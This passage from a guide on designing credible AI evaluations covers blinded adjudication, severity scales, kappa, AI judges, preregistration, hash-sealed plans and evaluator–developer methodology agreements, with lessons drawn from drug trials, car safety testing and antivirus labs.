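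A 2007 analysis of 42 other trials had found that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (interval 3% to 98%). RECORD, with 4,447 patients, was more reassuring. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives its hazard ratios, which compare event rates in the two groups (1 means no difference). The ratio was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) for cardiovascular death or hospitalisation and 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) for heart attacks.

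The US Food and Drug Administration asked for an independent review, and the Duke Clinical Research Institute judged the events again. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the results confirmed the original findings. The objection had been reasonable, and the second review answered it in a way that others could check.

That answer left the heart attack risk uncertain, because RECORD's confidence interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase from the earlier analysis. Judging the same patients again can correct mistakes, but narrowing the interval would require data on more heart attacks.

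Anyone rechecking an AI evaluation should include outputs that passed, because rechecking only the failures can lower the failure rate but never raise it. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* (Scirica, Im and colleagues, 2022) describes how the drug company Merck hired a second academic group after feedback from the regulator. The group judged the records without knowing who had received the drug, and it re-examined every suspected major cardiovascular event that the first committee had rejected. A committee that wanted to protect a product would do so mainly by rejecting events, so rechecking only the accepted ones would miss the problem.

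### Writing a severity scale

When Fraile Navarro and colleagues replicated the ChatGPT Health study, they counted advice to be seen that day and test at home as under-triage. Calling that a failure is defensible, and so is calling it reasonable advice. A scale with several levels can separate it from worse answers. For emergencies it might look like this:

| Level | Anchor: a patient who follows the advice… | Example |
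|---|---|---|
| 0 | reaches emergency care at once | "Go to the emergency room now." |
| 1 | reaches it within hours, because of a check they can do immediately | "See a doctor today. Test your ketones now, and go to the emergency room if they are high." |
| 2 | probably reaches care too late to avoid serious harm | "See your doctor in the next day or two." |
| 3 | doesn't seek care | "This will pass. Rest at home." |

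The anchors describe what happens to the patient, because judges can keep disagreeing about whether an answer was "somewhat inappropriate". For a coding agent, a useful anchor is whether the user can undo the damage. Borderline examples are the most valuable. For example, a patient who has no ketone test at home can't do the check in level 1, so the scale should include a rule for whether that moves the answer to level 2.

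People who know the subject should write the anchors before they see any outputs from the system under test. They can test the anchors on a few dozen outputs from another system, rewrite any wording that the judges interpret differently from one another, and then make no further changes. If they have outcome data from elsewhere, they can also apply the EXCEL investigators' criterion in advance and check that higher severity levels go with worse outcomes.

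The report should give the number of outputs at each severity level, so that a reader who finds level 1 acceptable can exclude those outputs and see what remains. Readers can't do this with an average severity score, which also counts three level 1 outputs as equal to one level 3 output.

### Blinded judges and Cohen's kappa

At least two judges should score each output independently, without knowing which system or condition produced it, and a third should settle disagreements. The evaluator needs to remove product names and formatting that reveals the source, and to mix in outputs from other systems so that the judges can't assume everything comes from the system being tested. At the end, the evaluator can ask the judges to guess the source of each output. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding didn't work. Blinding can't correct a definition that favors one side. A perfectly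 blinded committee in EXCEL would still have counted almost three times as many procedural heart attacks after surgery under one definition as under the other.

Two judges will agree on many outputs by luck, especially when most outputs are fine. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. Suppose two judges score 100 outputs:

| | Judge B: failure | Judge B: acceptable | Total |
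|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: failure | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Judge A: acceptable | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 outputs, so the observed agreement is 0.85. If each judge had handed out the same number of failures at random, both would have said "failure" on 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of outputs and "acceptable" on 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, for a chance agreement of 0.65. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved:

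κ = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose failures are rarer. Both judges flag one output, A alone flags eight, B alone flags seven, and both pass the other 84. They still agree 85% of the time, but chance agreement is now 84.4% and kappa is only 0.04. These judges hardly share an idea of what a failure is, and an evaluator who reported only "85% agreement" would hide that.

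The table also shows how much the headline figure depends on the rule for disagreements. In the first example the failure rate is 15% if both judges must agree and 30% if one is enough. In the second it is 1% or 16%. For a scale with several levels, a weighted kappa treats a disagreement between levels 0 and 3 as worse than one between 0 and 1.

Evaluators should publish the full table of verdicts along with kappa. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites Rao and Callison-Burch's survey of 24 papers on AI judges, which showed that the same verdicts can produce very different agreement figures depending on how researchers handle ties, invalid answers and abstentions. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the judges are right, because two judges who consistently apply the same bad definition will agree almost perfectly.

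### AI models as judges

AI judges are so common because paying two experts to read thousands of outputs is expensive. Epstein measured how often such a judge changes its ruling on the same move, using 378 moves from nine games of a policy exercise. In this exercise, a player proposes an action, a referee sets its difficulty, and a die roll decides whether it succeeds. Epstein had AI models referee the same actions again with the same die rolls. In one condition, the rulebook set the difficulty and the model could adjust the result within limits, giving reasons. In the other, the model set the difficulty itself. The table shows how many outcomes changed when the same model ruled a second time.

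| Judge | Adjusts the rulebook's ruling | Sets the difficulty itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than a rerun did, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. So how much freedom the judge had mattered more than which model it was. Epstein thinks the usual setup in AI evaluations, where a prompt gives some criteria and the judge chooses a score, is closer to the freer condition. If so, written anchors matter at least as much for AI judges as for human ones.

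Epstein hasn't yet tested whether the result also holds for grading an AI system's answers, which is a different task from refereeing a game. The reruns also took place six weeks after the first runs, so updates to the models may explain some of the changes. The exercise has no correct answers, so the experiment measures consistency and can't show which rulings were right.

Totals were much steadier than individual rulings. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Yorke's experiment, described in the first section, showed the same pattern in a more typical evaluation. A conclusion that depends on a few verdicts is therefore much more fragile than an overall rate. A later section explains how to count the verdicts a conclusion depends on.

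People need to check a random sample of cases, because checking only those where the AI judges are unsure didn't look promising in Epstein's data. The panel members could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 rulings. How much the panel disagreed also had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether it would overturn the rulebook's outcome.

The choice of judge model can still give a developer grounds to object. Epstein cites research by Panickssery et al. in which models favoured their own text, and did so more strongly when they were better at recognising it. An evaluator comparing several developers' systems should therefore show that the ranking stays the same with a judge from another company.

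A sample scored by blinded human judges also allows the evaluator to correct the AI judge's failure rate. The sample gives an estimate of the share of real failures the judge catches and the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags. Rearranging the formula from the first section gives

true rate = (measured rate − share wrongly flagged)/(share caught − share wrongly flagged)

For the two systems in that section's example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 50% and (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 50%, the true rate for both. The evaluator has to estimate the judge's errors separately for each system, because using one system's error rates for both would leave a false gap between them. When failures are rare, a random sample contains too few of them. At a 2% failure rate, 200 outputs would include only about four. In that case, the human judges should score extra outputs that the AI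 judge flagged, along with a large random sample of those it passed, and the evaluator should weight each group by its share of all outputs.

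## What does fixing the analysis in advance protect against?

An evaluator who has seen some results can still make almost any of the choices described so far. A developer can therefore allege that the evaluator tried many prompts, models and scoring rules, and published the combination that made the product look worst. This charge is hard to answer because the published report would look the same whether or not the charge was true.

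Researchers call this kind of search p-hacking when its goal is a statistically significant result, and it can produce a finding when there is no real effect. Suppose a chatbot gives men and women equally good advice, and an evaluator tests for a difference at the usual 5% significance level. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Twenty versions of a prompt tried on the same cases aren't independent, so the real chance would be lower than 64%, though probably still well above 5%. Even an honest evaluator carries out the same search if they keep correcting a prompt until the results look right and then stop.

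Preregistration gives an honest evaluator an answer to the charge that the analysis was chosen to fit the results. Before the data exist, the evaluator files a time-stamped record of the hypotheses, the method and the analysis. Readers can later compare this record with the published evaluation.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine adopted registration long before AI researchers took an interest in it. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 on. Before publication, investigators had registered all of the later trials but none of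 the earlier ones on ClinicalTrials.gov, which requires them to name their main outcome in advance.

Results from the later trials suggest that registration mattered. In 12 of the 25, investigators found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

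The comparison still doesn't prove that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly in these data, so anything else that changed around then could also explain it. For example, the institute became more directly involved in running its trials, and ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. Their tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so many of them were probably under way before anyone could register them.

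The tables make it less likely that the decline in trials showing a benefit came only from a change in what was measured. Many of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the risk of death. But among trials whose main outcome was death or a clinical event such as a heart attack or stroke, the number showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Registration probably explains part of the decline, but nobody can tell from these trials how much.

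### Why AI tests are harder to protect

A chatbot answers in seconds, so an evaluator can run the whole test, look at the results and then register the analysis plan as if it had come first. This is harder in a heart trial, where the data often don't exist until patients have spent years on the treatment. Rerunning a chatbot test with a different prompt also costs very little, so the evaluator can try several prompts and report the one that gives the result they want. A developer that publishes its own rerun can do the same to get the opposite result.

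In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many settings a researcher can try and the published paper doesn't reveal the number. Vaccaro is replying to Horton and colleagues, who doubted the benefit of registration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Cheap reruns do let a sceptic test the published result under other settings, though Vaccaro thinks few reviewers will bother. A developer facing a bad headline has a stronger motive, but it can show only that other settings give other results, not how many the evaluator tried.

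To demonstrate how much room there is for searching, Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that someone has just seen. The experiment covered every combination of these choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 9 |
| Instructions about the model's role | 3 |
| Distance of the anchor | 3 |
| Way of presenting the anchor | 3 |
| Estimation question | 5 |
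| Rule for outliers | 2 |
| All combinations | 2,430 |

For each combination, Vaccaro calculated an index that is 0 when the anchor has no effect and typically 0.3 to 0.6 in people. The results ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1. A researcher who chose which combinations to report could have concluded that AI models are anchored about as much as people, are unaffected, or shift their estimates away from the anchor.

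This range somewhat overstates the problem for an evaluation of one product, because the nine models may really behave differently, and the five questions are different test cases rather than different ways of analysing the same one. For a single model there are 270 combinations, or 54 for each question. That still leaves a lot of freedom, and many of these choices have no obvious default.

Vaccaro proposes a registration template for such experiments. The researcher records the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the limits on output and retries, the treatment of refusals, and the statistical test with its threshold. If an AI judge will score the answers, the researcher also records its version and prompt. If the researcher plans to check the result under other prompts or models, they have to list them all in advance and report them all afterwards.

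The pilot history is the part of the template that most directly addresses the charge of searching. In it, the researcher states how many versions of the prompt came before the registered one, which models they used in development, and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. In a separate statement, the researcher confirms that data collection hasn't begun. Readers can't verify either statement from the registration alone. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie, but expects the written record to make lying riskier.

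Few evaluators seem to publish their analysis plans in advance. A funding appeal on the site Manifund cites a check of 635 benchmarks that found no entry for preregistration in any of them. The check used the reporting framework from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which leaves plans made before a run to separate registries, so this result doesn't prove that nobody registered a plan. The appeal's author also read 29 published case studies from a Singapore programme for testing AI applications, and could work out the pass/fail rule in only three. The author is developing a registration tool, and so has an interest in finding this gap.

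### Registering before the model exists

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a way to prevent researchers from testing their procedure on the model that will provide the result before they register it. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, then registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the registered procedure on it to get the result. The researcher can't have tuned the prompt on that model because it didn't exist when the procedure was registered.

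To see how well this works, they used two tasks in which they knew there was nothing to find. In one, a model judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews, all from 2020, before AI could realistically have written them. In the other, it read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Across the full dataset, the second day had fewer calories half the time.

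The study ran both tasks on 20 models from four companies under 11 configurations, which differed in wording, examples and settings. Some configurations nudged the model towards a particular answer. A result counted as manipulated if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. The study then checked whether the same configuration produced a manipulated result on the next model released.

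| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated results | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked, because the next model didn't repeat them | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Repeated by the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Share of all usable results that crossed the threshold | 12% | 24% |

Most of these comparisons used models that had already been released. To test the approach on a future model, Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Seven configurations had produced manipulated results on the last model before the registration, but only one of them did so on Grok 4.20.

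The last row of the table, counted from the individual results in the paper, helps interpret the 73%. In the food-diary task, a configuration that had "worked" on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, barely more than the 24% for any configuration on any model. Searching the old models therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. But the small difference also suggests that many of the 44 results were luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. For the peer reviews, a configuration that had worked once was about twice as likely as usual to work again, so the search still gave some advantage.

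Waiting for a new model protects less against a prompt that slants the answers of many models in the same direction. In the food-diary task, the configuration with a few labelled examples crossed the threshold on 8 of the 17 models with usable results. Even when the researchers assumed that someone would deliberately register the most promising configuration, the protocol blocked at least 60% of manipulated results.

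### When the evaluation is about one named model

The protocol suits claims about AI models in general and studies that use a model as a measuring instrument. It can also suit a regulator or institute that tests every new version of a product, which can register the test for version 6 while version 5 is still on sale. It doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to know whether GPT-5.5 in particular gives dangerous advice, because testing the next model released won't answer that.

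If version 6 then fails, the developer can't say that the evaluator tuned the test on it. If version 6 passes, the result is ambiguous, since the developer may have fixed the fault or the original finding may have been a product of the search. Running the registered test on both versions at once helps separate these explanations. There is less evidence for this use. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one company's models at a time, the protocol still blocked at least half of the manipulated results, but there were few models per company. Waiting for one company's next model would also take longer, because the median wait of about ten days in their study was for a new model from any of four companies.

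For a model that is already available, the evaluator can register the prompts and scoring rules, then collect cases that didn't exist at registration. A second team could write them, or the evaluator could draw them from conversations that take place after the registration date. New cases guard against luck, much as fresh votes do on Chatbot Arena, but not against slanted instructions, which will slant the new answers as well. To address slanted instructions, the evaluator can register several reasonable wordings and report the result for each, as Vaccaro's template requires.

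In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) locked the plan for testing three existing models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on invented worlds with made-up laws of physics. In the hardest world, none of 15 attempts passed every required stage. The locked plan is good evidence that the pass mark didn't move after the results came in. It can't by itself show how many pass marks or worlds someone tried before locking it.

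### Sealing a plan with a hash

If a publicly registered plan includes the test cases, the developer could train its model on them. A hash commitment lets the evaluator fix the cases without revealing them. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

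Before the test, the evaluator puts the plan, the cases and the scoring rules into a file and publishes only the file's fingerprint, a cryptographic hash. After the test, it releases the file, and anyone can compute the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one. If the evaluator had swapped an easy case for a harder one in the meantime, the fingerprints would differ.

According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), such a commitment must be *binding*, so that the evaluator can't later reveal a different file, and *hiding*, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file's contents. A plain hash can fail to hide the contents. If the file contained only the sentence "The pass mark is 85%", the developer could hash the same sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched. The evaluator prevents this by adding a long string of random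 characters to the file and revealing it only with the rest of the file.

The fingerprint also needs a date that doesn't depend on the evaluator's word. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) measured, among other things, how often AI models repeat errors in EU laws that the EU has officially corrected. Gracia hashed the plan and the scripts for each step and had the fingerprints recorded on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is extremely hard to rewrite. For four of the steps, the record predates the first results. For three others, it came 5 to 22 minutes after them, so readers have only Gracia's own logs as evidence that the plan came first.

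Even an early timestamp proves only that the file existed by then. The evaluator could already have run the test. The tool in the Manifund appeal has this weakness, and its author says the main technical gap is the lack of a link between the sealed plan and the run that followed. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's logs may show when the evaluator's requests arrived. The evaluator could make this easier to check by listing in the sealed plan the accounts it will use, though it might still have practised from another account.

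An evaluator could also seal 20 different plans and reveal only the one that worked. Public registries make this harder. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes every registration public after a delay. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for testing AI research agents, accounts for repeated attempts statistically. The evaluator sets an overall limit on the risk of a false alarm, and every test it starts uses up part of that limit, even if it abandons the test after disappointing results. With an overall limit of 5%, for example, an evaluator could start five tests at 1% each.

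### The regulator that hadn't specified its test

A sealed plan protects an evaluator from accusations of changing the test, but the developer may still object that it couldn't have known what the test required. In *United States v. Chrysler*, the regulator lost on that ground, although nobody disputed its measurement.

A US safety standard required a car's seat belt anchorages to withstand a pull that rose to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds, and then to hold for another ten. Testers applied the pull through a metal block shaped like a human pelvis, but the standard didn't say where on the seat to put the block. Chrysler put it against the seat back, and its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus models passed. In 1995 a laboratory working for the regulator, NHTSA, put the block further forward, and one anchorage on a Cirrus gave way after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the test with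 the block forward and got similar results.

NHTSA sued to force a recall of about 91,000 cars and won in the lower court, but the appeals court reversed the decision in October 1998. In the court's opinion, *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*, Edwards (1998) held that a manufacturer can't be found out of compliance with a standard if the regulator hasn't given fair notice of what it requires. NHTSA pointed to a general notice from 1991, which said that cars must pass at any adjustment a standard leaves open. The court found this far too vague. NHTSA's own diagram of the test showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had tested other cars that way. By the time of the lawsuit, NHTSA was arguing that a different safety standard set the right range of positions, but the laboratory's test hadn't fully followed that standard.

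The court rejected NHTSA's claim that the cars broke the rules, but it did not decide that the anchorages were strong enough or overturn the finding that one of them could fail with the block forward. NHTSA had never alleged a safety defect, which would have been a separate ground for a recall. The fair-notice rule limits what a government agency can impose on a company, but it doesn't stop a university or a newspaper from publishing a test that the developer did not expect.

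The case is a warning, though, for a regulator that plans to fine an AI developer or block a product. The regulator should publish the harness, settings, answer format and scoring rules in advance, and keep only the test cases under seal. Publishing every detail has a drawback, since a carmaker that knows the exact position of the test block can strengthen its anchorages for that position alone. A regulator can reduce this problem by announcing a range and choosing a point within it at random. NHTSA's later interpretation, that the block could be anywhere from 2 to 6.5 inches from the seat back, would have worked if it had been in the standard from the start. For an AI system, the range could be a published set of prompt styles.

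### Bad plans and justified departures

A registered test can still measure the wrong thing. ARC Prize had fixed its ARC-AGI-3 harness in advance, and OpenAI's objection to it was still largely right. The EXCEL investigators had written their definition of a heart attack into the protocol, but other definitions were also defensible. Registration shows that an evaluator didn't choose a method because of its results, but the developer can still question whether the method was a good one.

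An evaluator may also discover partway through that the plan contains a mistake. If Apple had registered its River Crossing puzzles, it would have been absurd to keep counting the impossible ones as failures just to follow the plan. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to document any changes after a pilot and explain every departure in the final report. It also lets them adjust the analysis after a first look at the full data. This is sometimes necessary, but it again allows evaluators to search for an analysis that gives the result they want, so they should publish the result of the original analysis as well.

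Evaluators can plan some departures. Vaccaro suggests registering rules such as "if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, we will give the model more context". The evaluator can then adapt the test without making a new choice after seeing the data.

Gracia's study is a useful model for handling changes that nobody foresaw because it lists so many. In one step, Gracia searched a legal dataset for passages that the EU had corrected, and found the uncorrected version in 1,989 of 2,082 cases (95.5%). The search rule had failed its first accuracy check, getting 24 of 30 cases right. Gracia read the failures and changed the rule without sealing the new version, which then got 30 of 30 right on a fresh sample. Gracia states that the 95.5% depends on the changed rule, and also discloses that two AI systems replaced the lawyer who was supposed to review how serious the errors were. A critic can reasonably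 object to both changes, but the second looks more serious because an AI model had also made the original judgments.

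## Can evaluator and developer agree on the method before the results?

Even if an evaluator fixes the method in advance, the developer can still say it was a bad one. That objection is more credible before the test, when the developer can't yet be sure whether the method will help or hurt its product. In a methodology agreement, the developer can raise such objections early, because the two sides settle how the test will run and how the evaluator will score it before there are any results. In an adversarial collaboration, they go further and design the whole study together, usually with a neutral arbiter.

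### The FDA's special protocol assessment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made agreements of this kind with drug companies since the late 1990s. Under a special protocol assessment, a company asks the agency before a trial starts whether the outcome it plans to measure is acceptable. Without an agreement, a company can spend years on a trial and then hear from the agency that it measured the wrong outcome.

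The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment Guidance for Industry* (2018) sets out the procedure. The company usually meets the agency first, then submits a complete protocol with specific questions, and the FDA aims to answer within 45 days. The agreement covers the choices that decide whether the trial could support approval, such as who can enter it, the dose, the main outcome and the planned analysis, but not every detail of the protocol. If the company sends unrequested revisions during the review, the FDA ordinarily treats the original request as withdrawn and starts a new 45-day period, which discourages repeated redrafting.

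Once the trial has begun, the law allows changes to the agreement only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA's reviewing division decides that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to the drug's safety or effectiveness has been discovered since testing began. The FDA's examples of such issues include new data that cast doubt on the agreed outcome, new safety concerns, and false or missing information in the company's request. A company also loses the agreement's protection if it makes substantive changes to the protocol on its own. Following the protocol exactly does not guarantee approval, because the FDA still judges the application as a whole.

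In 2013 the FDA used the exception to revoke its agreement with the company Amarin on ANCHOR, a trial of Amarin's drug Vascepa in people with high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin had announced two years earlier that the drug had met the trial's main goal. According to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013), the agency no longer accepted a change in triglycerides as enough to show that a drug reduces cardiovascular risk in these patients. When Amarin asked it to reconsider, the agency said that studies of other drugs didn't support approval on that basis, according to BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall As FDA Won’t Reinstate SPA*. A larger trial, REDUCE-IT, later found about 25% fewer heart attacks and similar events with Vascepa than with a placebo, although critics suspect that the placebo, a mineral oil, did some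 harm. The drug may well prevent heart attacks, but ANCHOR couldn't have shown that it does.

Such reversals are rare. By the end of 2016, the FDA's drug centre had made more than 1,000 of these agreements and revoked less than 1% of them. That figure probably makes the agreements look a little safer than they are, because the FDA has little reason to revoke one if the trial fails or the company abandons the drug. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that each revocation makes the agreements less valuable, especially when the trial is finished or nearly finished.

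A drug company runs its own trial, and the FDA promises not to change its mind about the design. When an outside evaluator tests an AI system, the developer is the party most likely to dispute the design afterwards, so the developer needs to make that promise. In return, the evaluator needs to promise not to change the test.

### The anti-malware testing standard

Antivirus testing is a closer parallel, since independent labs test products whose makers, the vendors, might prefer to be left out. Labs and vendors both belong to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), version 1.2 of its rules, requires consultation but not consent. (Version 1.3 has since replaced it.)

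Under the 2019 rules, the lab must announce a test plan at least five business days before testing starts. The plan specifies the kinds of product, the policy on versions and settings, the method, the scoring and any procedure for disputes. A vendor can ask the lab to leave its product out, but the lab can refuse unless its own plan offers an opt-out.

Any vendor in the test can become a "participant" at no extra charge. A participant must tell the lab about any feature that would prevent accurate testing, and about any important difference between the version it supplied and the one customers get. In return, it can check how the lab configured its product and publish a comment next to the results. The lab can reply once to each comment. Vendors that decline to participate can comment only on why they declined.

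Vendors can't change their products during a test to affect the result, though they can release ordinary updates meant for all users. If something looks badly wrong, such as a detection rate that falls from 90% to 0% in a month, the lab must try to contact the vendor before calling the product defective. An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule for scores that seem far out of line with a model's other abilities, as OpenAI's early score on ARC-AGI-3 did.

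The lab also has to publish its funding, its conflicts of interest and how it obtained each product. If only some vendors took part in disputes about the results, it has to say that as well. A vendor will normally dispute only the samples its product missed, so disputes tend to raise the scores of the vendors who take part.

### Review by competitors in MLPerf

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems can train and run AI models. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit results with supporting code and logs. Before the organiser, MLCommons, publishes the results, these companies examine one another's entries and can object to anything that breaks the rules. Competitors make good reviewers because they have the expertise to spot a prohibited shortcut and a strong motive to report it.

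MLPerf also has a way to handle disagreements about what a fair comparison is. In its closed division, everyone has to run an equivalent model, so that the results can be used to compare the systems. In its open division, companies can change the model much more freely. A company that thinks the closed rules hold it back can demonstrate its system's performance in the open division without making the closed results harder to compare.

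This works less well as a model for unfavourable tests, because the companies choose which benchmarks to enter and can withdraw a result before publication. Peer review can catch an implausibly good published result, but not a bad one that a company never submitted. AMTSO's rules are stronger here, since a lab can buy a product and test it without the vendor's permission.

### Guidance for AI evaluators

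The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves the choice of method to the evaluator, but it helps in deciding what to negotiate. It says that scoring should always be the same for every model, while the best prompts and settings can differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do. A developer should therefore have a say in how its own model is run but should not get its own scoring rules.

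The guidance also recommends splitting the test cases into three sets: two to five cases for early exploration, a larger set for adjusting the prompts and settings, and an evaluation set that nobody looks at until the end. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the cases for adjustment and 20–30% for the final result. An evaluator could share the first two sets with the developer and keep the evaluation set secret. However, splitting the cases makes the final result less precise. With 400 independent cases and a failure rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about five points if the evaluator uses all of them for the final result, but about ten if it uses only 100. If cases are scarce, it makes sense to adjust the settings on far fewer than 70–80% of them.

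The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's view, describing practices at the forum's member AI companies. It says that reviews of a method are most valuable early, while the design can still change. This advice is about outsiders reviewing a developer's tests, but the same reasoning applies when a developer reviews an outsider's test. The report doesn't suggest that the two sides should agree on everything. In what it calls open-ended assessments, the outside assessor chooses the methods, and the report says that deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards may find weaknesses that tests agreed in advance would miss.

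There is good reason for the evaluator and developer to agree on only part of an evaluation in advance. The agreed part can produce a failure rate that the developer will find hard to dispute. In the other part, the evaluator searches freely for failures to show that they can occur. The evaluator should report the two sets of results separately, because adding failures from the free search to the agreed test would bias the rate.

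### What to put in a methodology agreement

An agreement for an AI evaluation could be only a few pages long. These are the main terms to settle.

| Term | What the two sides settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model or product, and how the evaluator gets access | The version on sale on 1 March, through an ordinary paid account |
| Settings | Harness, memory, reasoning effort, number of attempts | One run in the common harness and one with the developer's settings |
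| Scoring | Severity levels, judges, and the rule for refusals and errors | A refusal to answer a harmless question counts as a failure |
| Claim | Which sentence each possible result would support | "Fails in more than 10% of cases" requires an interval entirely above 10% |
| Objections to the plan | The deadline, and what an objection has to include | Ten working days, with a named fault and a proposed alternative |
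| Changes | What can reopen the agreement once testing starts | A fact that neither side could have known beforehand |

Small errors in a test plan can cause the disputes the plan is supposed to prevent. The antivirus lab AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) says in one place that the lab downloads malware through the Opera browser and in two others that it uses Firefox. A vendor whose browser extension works in only one of them could fairly object if the lab used the other.

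A practice run is the best way to find such problems. The evaluator and the developer both run the same 20 or so practice cases and compare the outputs. If the developer's copy of the system does much better, they look for the cause before the real test, while neither side has a result to defend. The International Network's guidance includes a similar check, in which evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies.

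The evaluator should keep the test cases secret but describe how it will choose them. It can write a large pool of cases, seal the pool with a hash and let a computer draw the test set at random. The draw depends on a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the pool and the seed can repeat the draw exactly. If the developer knew both in advance, it could work out which cases were coming.

The evaluator shouldn't choose the seed either. Suppose a system fails 20% of the cases in a large pool, and the evaluator already knows which ones. The failure rate in a random sample of 100 has a standard deviation of about four points. An evaluator who tried 1,000 seeds and kept the worst sample would get a failure rate of about 33%. To rule this out, the two sides can agree to use a seed that neither can predict or control, such as the result of a national lottery drawn after the evaluator has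 sealed the pool and the developer has fixed the version.

### Does an agreement give the developer a veto?

An agreement gives the developer a veto if its signature is required to run the test or publish the results. AVLab's plan shows how a developer can have a veto after the test as well as before. It lets vendors opt out after giving feedback if they give a reason. In a dispute, AVLab and the vendor can agree to remove the disputed samples, publish the result under an anonymous name, or not publish it.

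AVLab has to consent to these changes, so vendors don't strictly have a veto. But vendors pay AVLab for continuing participation, which includes detailed data and the right to use its certificates in marketing, so it has a reason to keep them happy. A few samples can determine whether a product earns AVLab's top certificate, which requires a score of 99.6%. A product that misses 3 of 500 samples scores 99.4% and falls short, but if the two sides drop two of the missed samples, it scores 99.8% and passes. Dropping them is right if they were harmless files, but readers need to know that they were dropped and what the score was before.

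Another lab, AV-Comparatives, also lets vendors review the samples they missed, but its *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* says that the decision on what counts as malware "is ultimately up to us". AI evaluators should also keep the final decision. They should give the developer a fixed period to comment and go ahead with the test if it doesn't respond. The FDA's system works without a veto too, since a company that fails to reach agreement can start its trial anyway and let the FDA judge the results.

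If the two sides still disagree about a setting, the evaluator should run and report both versions, as ARC Prize eventually did. If that costs too much, it can run the second version on a random subset of the cases. The evaluator should run only its own version if the developer's would answer a different question, for example if the developer wants to test a chatbot for teenagers using only adult accounts. It should then publish the developer's objection with its reasons for rejecting it.

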